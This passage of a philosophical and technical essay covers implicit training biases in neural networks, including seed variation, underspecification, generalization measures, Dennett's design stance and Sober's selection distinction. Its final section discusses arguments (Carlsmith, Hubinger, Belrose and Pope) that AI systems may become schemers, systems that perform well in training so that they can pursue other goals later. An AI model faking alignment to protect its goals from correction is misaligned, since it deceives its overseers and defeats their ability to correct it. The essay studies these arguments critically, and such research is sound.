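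### Changing only the seed

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same source, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

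McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is often correct on the training data. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not imply the second, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Sentence | False conclusion | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
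|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Results for the first type, in which the subject and object change places, ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The standard deviation was 17 points, so the range did not come from one or two unusual copies. On the third type, every copy nearly always accepted the conclusion, as it did for passive sentences whose conclusion really followed.

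D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in image classifiers. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data, though these networks may behave differently on other data. To test this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much larger set of images. The copies started from the same pretrained weights but differed in their seeds and in the starting values of the weights added for fine-tuning.

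| Test pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

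Accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted which networks would do well on the altered ones. Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual pictures. The ResNet-50 networks were all about equally accurate on ObjectNet, but on average a pair of them gave different answers for 51% of its pictures, compared with 16% for ImageNet.

### Systematic differences and chance

An average over many seeds can be predictable even when individual networks are not. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' average accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. Another 50 networks trained with new seeds should show nearly the same average drop. But nobody can tell whether a particular seed will produce a better or worse network than average without training it.

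Some of the variation in test error between seeds arises because a finite test set contains examples that one network happens to get right and another happens to get wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) estimates how much variation would remain on unlimited test data. For 1,000 fine-tuned copies of the smaller standard version of BERT, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, but the estimate for unlimited data was 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's apparent variation was therefore noise from the finite test set, while some copies of the larger model really were better than others.

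The differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies also appear in their weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that relied more on grammar lie in separate basins of the loss. The training set-up allows both outcomes, and small random differences early in a run may determine which one occurs.

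D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make likely in every run. In one such failure, an earlier classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors drew around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink predicted the labels in the training data, so ignoring it would have made the classifier less accurate on that data. Someone who knew about the ink could have predicted this failure without knowing the seed.

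Their study of eye disease found a failure that did depend on the seed. Ten networks that differed only in their initial weights for fine-tuning varied more in accuracy on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the extra variation. We can predict that accuracy on the new camera will be uncertain, but not which network will do best. A similar test of skin-disease classifiers gave weaker evidence, because the differences between networks were mostly consistent with test noise, except for one skin type.

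McCoy and colleagues suggest that stronger inductive biases or more varied training data would make a network's behavior depend less on the random seed. Either change would leave fewer equally good solutions that training could reach by chance.

### Measures that predict generalization

If a bias towards flat or small-norm solutions explains generalization, the flatness or norm of a trained network should help predict its test accuracy. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested 40 such measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR10 and on photographs of house numbers, and varied seven settings, including the optimizer, learning rate, depth and weight decay. They stopped each run at the same training loss, then compared each measure with the generalization gap, which is the error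 on new data minus the error on the training data.

A measure scored 1 if it ranked the networks in the same order as their generalization gaps, −1 if it ranked them in the opposite order, and about 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. This score can be misleading. A measure that identified only a network's depth would score 0.362, because depth affects generalization in these experiments. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated scores for groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged them, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

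Measures based on sharpness performed best overall. Many measures based on norms had negative scores, especially when training was noisy, so networks with larger norms tended to have smaller generalization gaps. A theoretical bound that multiplies the spectral norms of the layers was one of the worst. A small norm did not reliably indicate good generalization in these networks, although an optimizer may end up at a solution with a small norm in a linear model.

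Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average can hide complete failures. Suppose a measure correctly predicts the effect of 95 out of 100 changes to the training set-up and gets the other five wrong every time. Its average error is only 5%, but it can't explain in general why networks generalize. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case, checking whether the measure and the generalization gap changed in the same direction between pairs of experiments.

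Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. In the worst case, none did better than chance, and each one was wrong every time for at least one kind of change. A measure can fail this demanding standard and still be useful in most situations. When they changed one setting at a time, most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed, but no measure was reliable in every case when the width or depth changed.

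A measure can predict generalization without causing it. For example, the norm of a linear classifier's weights can appear in a valid bound on its test error, but doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm without changing any classification. The norm is informative only because of how the data and the training method produced the weights, so its relationship with test error may not hold if either changes.

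Later work cast doubt on sharpness as an indicator of generalization, although it had done best in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. It was already known that a ReLU network's sharpness can change while its function stays the same, for example when we double one layer's weights and halve the next layer's. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even versions of sharpness that avoid this problem were poor indicators. They worked in some restricted comparisons, such as ResNets on CIFAR10 with particular data augmentation, but the correlation was much weaker for vision transformers and no longer clearly positive across all the models together. More recently, *Position* has argued that many other generalization measures are also fragile. Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with these failures because they come from closely related models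 with almost the same loss on the same text.

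## Whether the biases belong to the network's design

When gradient descent starts from zero, the two-weight network from the opening example outputs 2 for the new input (0, 1). Someone who predicts that output relies on a fact about the training process that does not appear in the objective. Whether this is a prediction from the network's design depends on what the design includes. The argument for including the biases of the optimizer and the architecture has four premises:

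1. A design-stance prediction starts from what the process that made the network selected for.
2. The stated objective does not settle how the network behaves out of distribution, on inputs of a kind that training did not contain.
3. The biases are systematic, and people can know them before training.
4. The biases change the prediction.

If all four premises are true, a design-stance prediction of out-of-distribution behavior must include the biases. Without the premise about selection, it follows only that a good prediction must use them, and someone could accept that while denying that the biases belong to the design.

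### How well the premises hold

For Dennett, a design divides a system into parts with functions, and we predict the system's behavior by assuming that each part does its job. This leaves open how we learn what the job is. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports an ambiguity that the philosopher Ruth Millikan noticed. We can start from what a thing is actually disposed to do, or from what people or natural selection designed it to do. If actual dispositions are enough, the training history doesn't matter, because we can test the finished network and extrapolate.

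Millikan prefers to start from an organism's history. She imagines an organism that behaves rationally by accident. If we knew this, we would be foolish to expect it to keep doing so. Similarly, tests that cover only familiar inputs do not show that a network will keep behaving well on unfamiliar ones. The premise about selection is therefore reasonable, but not everything a process produces was selected for, and the argument depends on that difference.

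The claim that the objective does not fully determine a network's behavior is well supported. Diffusion models are a partial exception, since their objective has a single best function, but trained networks seldom reach it. A separate objection is that the design stance may not apply to unfamiliar inputs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* compares some changes in a system's inputs to Dennett's liquid helium, which defeats any prediction from the design because it stops a machine's parts from working. An unfamiliar input does not have that effect. The two-weight network performs the same multiplications and addition on (0, 1) as on (2, 1).

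Only some biases are systematic and predictable. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about short programs was a good guide to which inputs transformers can handle, but the early finding that image classifiers prefer shape to color was a poor guide to how they treat texture. The argument can therefore include a bias only after someone has shown that it recurs.

A bias can also change the weights without changing the prediction, as weight decay does when it only rescales weights that feed into a normalization step. On familiar inputs, knowing the objective may be enough. In Cortesi and colleagues' financial forecasts, changing the optimizer noticeably altered individual predictions but hardly changed the size of the errors.

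### Spandrels

Biologists have a similar dispute about which features of an organism natural selection explains. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) begins with St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. These spaces exist because nobody can put a dome on rounded arches without creating them. Each one contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, and the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architects built the arches to hold them.

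Gould and Lewontin accuse many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These "adaptationists" split an organism into traits and explain each trait as shaped by selection for some use. Queller (1995) suggests that Gould and Lewontin may have invented this class of biologists.

A spandrel, the triangular space left between arches that support a dome, has no purpose of its own. But anyone who knows that a dome will rest on four arches can predict four spandrels without knowing what artists will put there. Predictions from a design can therefore include by-products without implying that they have functions. The argument for including the biases in the network's design is strong if it concerns what follows from the training process, but weaker if it concerns what the network's features are for.

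Dennett defended adaptationism because his own method also assumes good design. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), he grants that careless adaptationist thinking has pitfalls but denies that they are a fundamental objection. He returns to the cathedral in *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996) and admits that he made an engineering mistake when he claimed that the triangular surfaces were aesthetic choices, since they also help to support the dome. In his view, the mosaics are one adaptation that makes use of an earlier one, so the example does little harm to adaptationism.

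This reply shows that an apparent by-product can turn out to have a function, and the same could be true of an implicit bias. Developers tend to keep training methods whose networks do well on test data. If a bias improves test results, it helps explain why the method survives, even if nobody understands the bias. By Butlin's account of functions, improving those results could then be the bias's function. But if the bias also changes how the network behaves on inputs that nobody tested, that effect cannot have helped the method survive, so it is a by-product. Out-of-distribution behavior often falls into this category.

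### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober devised a distinction that makes the premise about selection more exact. By his definitions in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

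Suppose someone pours marbles through a filter with round holes. All the round marbles are red, and all the square ones are some other color. Only red marbles come through, so there is selection of red marbles. But the filter selects for roundness, because a green round marble would pass and a red square one would not. Jerry Fodor, whose attack on Darwinism Sober is answering, accepts this conclusion because it follows from how the filter works.

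We can apply the same test to the two-weight network. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (4, 2), the smallest weights that fit the example. Starting from (0, 5), it ends at (2, 6) and stays there, although (4, 2) is smaller. Plain gradient descent doesn't respond to the size of the weights, so it involves selection of small weights but not selection for them. Adding weight decay makes training select for small weights. It shrinks larger weights more, so the network drifts from (2, 6) towards (4, 2).

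This distinction does not match the one between written and unwritten terms. Sharpness is not written into the objective, but at the edge of stability, gradient descent moves away from a perfect fit because the fit's sharpness exceeds a limit. By Sober's test, training therefore selects for sharpness below that limit.

The premise about selection therefore counts some implicit biases as part of the design but not others. The preference for small weights under plain gradient descent does not count, even though it gives the right output for (0, 1) when training starts from zero. *The natures of selection* questions whether biologists have any principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to fitness. This is less of a problem for networks, because experimenters can change the starting weights or the optimizer and keep everything else fixed.

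### Simplicity without selection for it

Natural selection can act only on the forms that mutation and development produce. If they produce some forms far more often than others, this can affect the outcome as much as selection does. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulation of square tiles that stick together.

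Each genome is a string of bits that describes up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges attach to which. The tiles assemble into a shape, and the shape's fitness depends only on its size and is highest at 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size, all equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. If every shape were equally likely, one of these 17 would result about once in 770,000 runs. In the simulations, these 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population.

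Symmetric shapes are common because they repeat the same parts, so they need fewer kinds of connection and more genomes produce them. When Johnston and colleagues drew genomes at random, without selection, the 16-tile shapes appeared with similar frequencies. Selection therefore explains the size of the shapes, and development explains their symmetry, which the fitness function alone gives no reason to expect.

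Johnston and colleagues compare their result with neural networks, citing the experiments in which random weights mostly produced simple functions and SGD found the same functions with similar probability. The comparison fits the architectural prior well but the optimizer less well, because Peleg and Hein found that networks trained with SGD from standard initial weights generalized much better than networks found by guessing weights at random.

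Johnston and colleagues also examined 34,287 protein complexes and found that the most common structures were simple and symmetric. This evidence from nature is harder to interpret, because symmetry might itself be useful to a protein. *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) explains that testing for such a bias requires knowing which forms could have evolved but did not. It also agrees that asymmetry can be an advantage, as it may be in brains. In the simulation, Johnston and colleagues could count every possible shape. Researchers who study networks can do something similar by drawing random weights and seeing which functions result.

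A bias in which forms development produces can even outweigh a difference in fitness. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established. Suppose form A has an advantage of 0.01 and form B an advantage of 0.1, but mutations produce A 1,000 times as often. Each new A has a 2% chance and each new B a 20% chance, so A becomes established 100 times as often as B.

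In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) found this effect in populations of biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate the power of selection. Over a range of fitness values, the more frequent figure took over the population before the fitter one. They also describe a case in natural RNA. Molecules of a certain length can fold into about 10¹² rough shapes, yet all 68 shapes in a database of functional RNA are among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection still matters, because a random sequence would seldom be useful.

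Shah and colleagues' image classifiers may be similar, because they used a simple feature instead of a more reliable complex one. But the mechanism differs, since a population tries many variants while gradient descent follows a single path.

### Objections to including the biases

Dennett separates the design stance from the physical stance by whether a prediction depends on the physical condition of the particular machine, and he counts a computer's program as the "impermanent part of its design". Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights in a linear model on any computer that runs it correctly, so predicting this result does not require the physical stance, even if the bias is a fact about a mechanism.

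The objection is right about functions, though. Dennett points out that a diagram is not a design if it omits what the parts are for, and a list of biases may omit this too. The best reply is to take the design stance towards the training program. People wrote its instructions, and its parts have clear jobs, such as calculating the loss or updating the weights. We can predict properties of the network from those instructions, just as we can predict a chess computer's move from its program. The biases then belong to the design of the training program, and whether a part of the network has a function remains a separate question.

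Another objection is that nobody chose the biases, which matters if a design requires a designer, as Fodor and the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe maintain. Vermaas and colleagues conclude that Dennett's design stance is two stances, one that assumes a designer with intentions and one that does not. They illustrate the difference with ancient Babylonian vessels that contain iron and copper. The vessels look like batteries if we consider what they would be good for. But their makers may have believed that the metals would protect sacred scrolls from divine terror, in which case the vessels could be scroll containers.

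If a feature belongs to a network's design only when someone intended it, convolution qualifies when developers choose it to make the network treat a pattern the same way everywhere in a picture. The limit on sharpness does not qualify, because nobody planned it. Nobody planned the rule that a classifier uses to recognize pandas either. Anyone who treats the training process as the designer no longer requires intention, so they cannot exclude the biases for being unintended.

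The version without a designer has the opposite problem, because an observer could give any bias a function. Vermaas and colleagues let the person who makes the prediction assign the functions. If a light switch sparks a gas explosion, an investigator can say the switch functioned as a detonator. Millikan's appeal to history is stricter, because the process that made a thing has to support the claim about its function.

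A design can include rules about training without including the whole training run. If everything in training counted as design, the only way to predict a network might be to train it again. That would defeat the purpose of the design stance, which people adopt because it takes less work than predicting from physics. Computing the central flow, for example, takes more work than training the network, but the flow also yields a rule that takes almost no work to apply, which is that the sharpness stays at or below about 2/η.

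Another worry is that someone can always invent a bias after seeing the result, like the empty penalty that is zero only on the network that training produced. Gould and Lewontin make the same complaint about adaptive stories. In one of their examples, the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The males attacked the dummy less each time, and Barash concluded that they guard against rivals mainly before the eggs are laid.

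Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males may have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs had appeared. Other researchers later repeated the study with a related species and did not find the behavior. They proposed an adaptive explanation that covered both results, which makes it hard to say what evidence could have counted against the theory.

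Explanations based on simplicity bias carry the same risk. Researchers can avoid it by first choosing a measure of simplicity and then varying the suspected cause, as Mingard and colleagues did with the initial weights of tanh networks.

The last objection is that if the bias is part of the design, a network that learns the wrong goal is working as designed, so it seems that we can't call its failure a malfunction. Suppose the correct output for (0, 1) is 6. The two-weight network that started from zero outputs 2, although every step of training and every multiplication went as it should. We can reasonably accept that nothing malfunctioned. Dennett distinguishes malfunctions from weaknesses in a design, and this is a weakness.

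Developers can still call the output a failure because it isn't what they wanted, but that standard comes from their intentions, not from the training history. Vermaas and colleagues describe a dilemma that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised about the two standards. An artifact malfunctions relative to what its designers or users intended. Either the same is true of organisms, in which case natural selection alone cannot give them a design, or organisms and artifacts need different accounts. Vermaas and colleagues admit that having two design stances does not solve this problem.

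A trained network has both a history of selection and developers with intentions, so "malfunction" is ambiguous unless we say which of the two we are judging the network against. The difference matters in practice because developers can restore a corrupted file, but if a bias caused the failure, training the network again in the same way will probably reproduce it.

### Four changes to a training run

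These replies suggest three criteria for counting a bias as part of the design. Its effect should recur when only the random seed changes. Someone should be able to predict the effect with less work than a training run takes. And changing the supposed cause should change the effect. A bias that meets all three can support a design-stance prediction even if it has no function.

A change of optimizer can meet all the criteria. In Wilson and colleagues' artificial classification problem, we can calculate beforehand which labels Adam and gradient descent will give to new examples. The financial forecasts meet the criteria only in part. The optimizer had a larger effect than the random seed in most of the architectures, but nobody had a rule for calculating the new predictions in advance.

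The effect of the learning rate depends on the model. In the two-weight network with squared error, gradient descent from zero reaches (4, 2) at any learning rate below 0.2 and diverges above 0.2, so the learning rate doesn't affect which solution a successful run finds. In a deep network at the edge of stability, the learning rate sets the limit on sharpness. This effect on the weights counts as part of the design, but we often can't predict its effect on the outputs. D'Angelo and colleagues' image classifiers are a more useful case, because the initial learning rate had a repeatable effect on test error.

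The effect of a particular seed fails the criteria, because nobody could tell from the seed how well one of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT would do on the sentences designed to expose its shortcut. Gould and Lewontin describe a similar situation among *Cerion* land snails in the West Indies. On windy, rocky coasts, the snails almost always evolve white, thick, squat shells. The shells can become white in two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains the kind of shell, but Gould and Lewontin see little point in asking why one island's snails evolved a particular combination. Similarly, the wide range of scores among the BERT copies can belong to the design even though no single copy's score does.

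Some rounding errors meet all three criteria, even though a rounding error looks like the clearest case of a physical fault. One example is the rounding that stopped learning in Prieto and colleagues' grokking experiments. Before training, we can calculate from the number format how large the correct answer's lead must be for this to happen. The problem recurs across seeds, and more precise arithmetic delays it.

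Whether this is a malfunction depends on how finely we divide the system. Dennett notes that a computer's smallest functional parts can be strategy generators, multipliers or transistors, depending on the level of description. If we treat the softmax function as a smallest part, it has failed at its job of producing probabilities, but if we divide the system into 32-bit adders, every part has worked as designed. Other rounding errors behave more like random seeds. Some chips add long lists of numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the last digits unpredictably, and a small early difference can then grow during training.

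### Objective, constraint or neither

We can add the biases that meet the criteria to the objective, treat them as constraints on how training pursues the objective, or leave them out. The two-weight network shows how the predictions of these three approaches differ. Its training example has the input (2, 1) and the correct answer 10, and the table gives the output that each approach predicts for (0, 1).

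| Basis of the prediction | Training starts at (0, 0) | Training starts at (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective only | any number | any number |
| Objective plus a tiny L2 penalty | 2 | 2 |
| Objective, with weights moving only along (2, 1) | 2 | 6 |
| Actual output | 2 | 6 |

Leaving the biases out suits someone who wants to know what the network's parts are for, since it keeps by-products from being mistaken for functions. It also works for inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs, it yields no prediction rather than a false one.

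Adding a term to the objective gives a definite answer, but the term has to be the right one. In this example, the right term is the weights' distance from their starting point rather than their size. For a single ReLU neuron, Vardi and Shamir proved that no informative function of the weights works. An added term can also wrongly suggest that training selects for small weights, when plain gradient descent passes Sober's test only for low loss.

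Treating the biases as constraints avoids that suggestion and has a precedent in Dennett's chess example. The player predicts the computer's move from its goals, the rules and the starting position, but nobody would call the starting position one of the computer's goals. Starting weights, limits on sharpness and functions that an architecture cannot compute can all naturally be treated as constraints too. Gould and Lewontin likewise argue that constraints on how bodies develop can explain more about evolution than the selection that acts within those constraints.

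A constraint may still be too weak to determine the outcome. In Vardi and Shamir's example, the weights can move only along combinations of the three training inputs, but when γ is not zero, those combinations include every direction. The constraint then excludes nothing, so we have to follow the path of training to predict where it ends.

Constraints can also be too strong, because many biases only make an outcome likely. The 17 most symmetric shapes made up about 30% of the results in Johnston and colleagues' simulations, so a rule that allowed only those shapes would have been wrong about 70% of the time. Predictions from biases of this kind, including the architectural prior, have to be probabilistic.

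## Arguments from training biases to the goals of AI systems

Some researchers use the biases of training to predict what goals an AI system will develop. They worry most about scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as performing well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer can behave exactly like an honest system throughout training, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

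Arguments about which goal training will produce share a form: several goals would earn the same reward, and a bias of the training process favors a certain kind. Our predictions for the two-weight network had the same form, but there we could calculate the bias exactly.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates this form of argument with a classifier that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. The classifier could use color or shape, and testing it with the colors swapped is the only way to tell which. He says that gradient descent consistently picks color, but Ritter and colleagues' networks were biased toward shape. A bias measured on one task may therefore not hold on another.

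An earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), introduced the modern idea of scheming. It considers networks that internally search for actions that score well on an objective they represent. A bias towards short descriptions favors such networks, because a search procedure and a goal can take less space than a list of responses to every situation. A limit on running time works against them, because searching takes longer than looking up a stored response. Both biases can also favor a goal that is shorter to describe or quicker to compute than the intended one. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure either bias in trained networks.

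### Path dependence

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger acknowledges that researchers understand these biases poorly, so he considers two possibilities. Under high path dependence, early differences between similar training runs persist and can lead to very different systems, while under low path dependence the runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens early on.

Hubinger cited McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT and the unreliability of reinforcement learning as evidence for high path dependence. He cited grokking and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling as evidence for low path dependence. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

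The evidence for that view is weaker than it looks. Whether a network groks depends on its weight decay and can vary between runs. Mingard and colleagues compared networks on familiar kinds of digits, but a schemer would differ from an honest system mainly in unfamiliar situations.

In both cases, Hubinger assumes that training eventually covers so many situations that a system can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. Three kinds of system would then perform equally well:

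- An internally aligned system has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned system aims to find out what the developers want and to do it. Its goal is a pointer to something in its model of the world.
- A deceptively aligned system has some other long-term goal and cooperates in order to pursue that goal later.

If the path matters, the outcome depends on how easily gradient descent can reach each kind. Early in training, a system has only what Hubinger calls proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, in a video game where the coin is always at the right edge, moving right is a good proxy for getting the coin.

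To produce an internally aligned system, training must perfect the proxies before the system learns that it is in training. Hubinger considers this unlikely because, once a proxy works fairly well, refining it adds little reward, so gradient descent also improves the system's knowledge of the world, including its knowledge of training.

A corrigibly aligned system avoids this problem but needs an accurate pointer to the training objective. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if it sees a person first. Errors like this in a system's pointer lower its reward, and correcting them all takes many training steps.

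Deception requires only one kind of change, extending the proxies into the future. A system that wants to collect coins indefinitely, and knows it is in training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Its performance then improves at once because it uses everything it knows about what the developers want. After that, all long-term goals earn the same reward, so the reward does not push gradient descent to change the system's goal.

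Hubinger makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, where the intended goal may be easy to learn directly.

The path argument depends on how much reward each small change to the network gains, which Hubinger does not measure. Gradient descent can't jump to a finished schemer, so a slightly longer-term goal must already perform slightly better. Carlsmith asks whether it would, and notes that before a system understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it sacrifices immediate reward. A schemer's goal also might not stay fixed. Hubinger grants that regularization could still alter it, and Carlsmith suggests that it might drift from one long-term goal to another.

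### Counting, simplicity and speed

If the path doesn't matter, we can compare the finished systems. Hubinger divides each one into a model of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. He assumes the first two parts are the same in every system, because all of them must understand the world and plan well. Any differences in complexity then come from the goal.

An internally aligned system has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to specify an accurate pointer to what they want. A deceptively aligned system can have the simplest long-term goal available, such as collecting coins or stamps, so its advantage in simplicity grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated. The counting version of the argument is that only one goal exactly matches the developers' wishes and a few pointers lead to it, but almost any long-term goal can motivate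 deception.

The division into parts may be wrong. A schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, and Carlsmith points out that this reasoning might require extra weights. The total description could then be longer even if the goal is shorter. He also questions whether a general preference for simplicity would extend to goals. Such a preference helps a network predict the world if the world's patterns are simple, but the network has no correct goal to discover in the same way.

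A bias toward speed favors honest systems, because a schemer must work out that cooperation serves its goal before it can decide what to do, while an internally aligned system can act on its goal directly. Hubinger nevertheless expects this bias to be too weak to prevent deception, because developers build large models that can do more computation. He cites an experiment in which language models of different sizes learned to translate. The smallest models that fitted the training data perfectly had the worst loss on new text, which suggests that selecting for the least computation would make models generalize badly. But the experiment varied the size of the network's internal representation, so it provides little evidence about how much a speed bias would penalize a few extra steps of reasoning.

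Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion, guessing that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure or making them rely on written reasoning that people can read. Neither he nor Hubinger reports a measurement of how much the extra reasoning reduces reward.

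Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect the outcome of training. It might contribute to reward, for instance if a goal that uses fewer weights leaves more of them for other tasks. Or it might be an extra criterion, which training favors independently of its effect on reward. The architectural prior is a criterion of this kind. To test whether simplicity contributes to reward, we would need to compare the rewards of systems with simpler and more complex goals. To test whether it is an extra criterion, we would need to know how often training produces each goal when the rewards are equal.

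### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith estimates the advantage for a model with a trillion weights. If the model uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes at most about a million weights on average. A schemer whose goal took only one weight would then need at most about a million fewer weights, or a millionth of the model.

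Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate an honest system. It might save only the extra weights needed to use that concept as a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, a 50-bit label is enough to identify each one. At one weight per bit, pointing to an ordinary concept instead of the easiest one takes at most about 50 extra weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's advantage may be very small.

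How much 50 bits matters depends on how the simplicity bias works. If simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other tasks, 50 weights out of a trillion should hardly affect the reward. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a given network, 50 bits would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as probable. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that SGD selects networks in proportion to their simplicity. His estimate therefore limits the difference in complexity, but not its effect on which goal training produces.

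Hubinger uses bits to describe how strongly training favors deception. He thinks developers might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage for honest systems with a fairly simple method, but might have to redesign training if the disadvantage is 10,000 bits. He does not know where the true figure lies between these two. Finding out would require measuring how quickly the probability of a goal falls as its description gets longer. Mingard and colleagues measured something similar for the outputs of small networks with seven inputs, but neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith reports such a measurement for goals.

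If training strongly favored simple goals, and maximizing hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect systems to have that goal even if their training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction. Someone could avoid it by supposing that concepts that matter during training are easier to use as goals, but that would also make honest systems more likely, since the intended goal matters a great deal during training.

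A strong simplicity bias also conflicts with the usual motive for scheming. A schemer is supposed to cooperate so that training does not change its goal. If training will replace that goal with a simpler one regardless, cooperation does not protect it.

### The analogy with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the number of possible goals is no evidence about which one training will find. They address two arguments from Carlsmith's report. According to the strict counting argument, more schemers than honest systems would get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version, in which he argues only that a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

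Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument about memorization. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of them give wrong answers to almost all the other questions. Such networks do generalize, although we would conclude from counting functions that the network had practically no chance of learning to add. Wider networks usually do better, although we would expect them to do worse because they can represent more bad functions.

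They argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor one. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Treating the six faces of a die as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/6, but treating all its possible orientations as equally likely implies that the die should usually come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner. Counting goals has the same problem unless we have a measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each set of networks.

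*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument, in which the more numerous outcome is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. For neural networks, the biases of training are the kind of reason that could override the count.

One reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay is to count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose a network has 8 million bits of memory, and a table of memorized answers takes up half of them. The other 4 million bits can have any values, so 2^4,000,000 settings contain the table. A general rule that takes only 8,000 bits leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so far more settings contain the rule than the table. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that the network will generalize.

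On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are the same, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. If training filled in a 50-bit address for the goal at random, it would have a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of picking one particular concept. The simplicity argument gives the same factor when each bit halves the probability.

The reply restores the argument's form but doesn't provide the measure it needs. Training does not fill in a goal at random, and the memory example assumes that real networks store programs as a computer does. In the same discussion, a defender of the counting argument concedes that he has no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception is likely in neural networks. Belrose doubts that neural networks' preference for simple functions has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, on which much of this reasoning is based.

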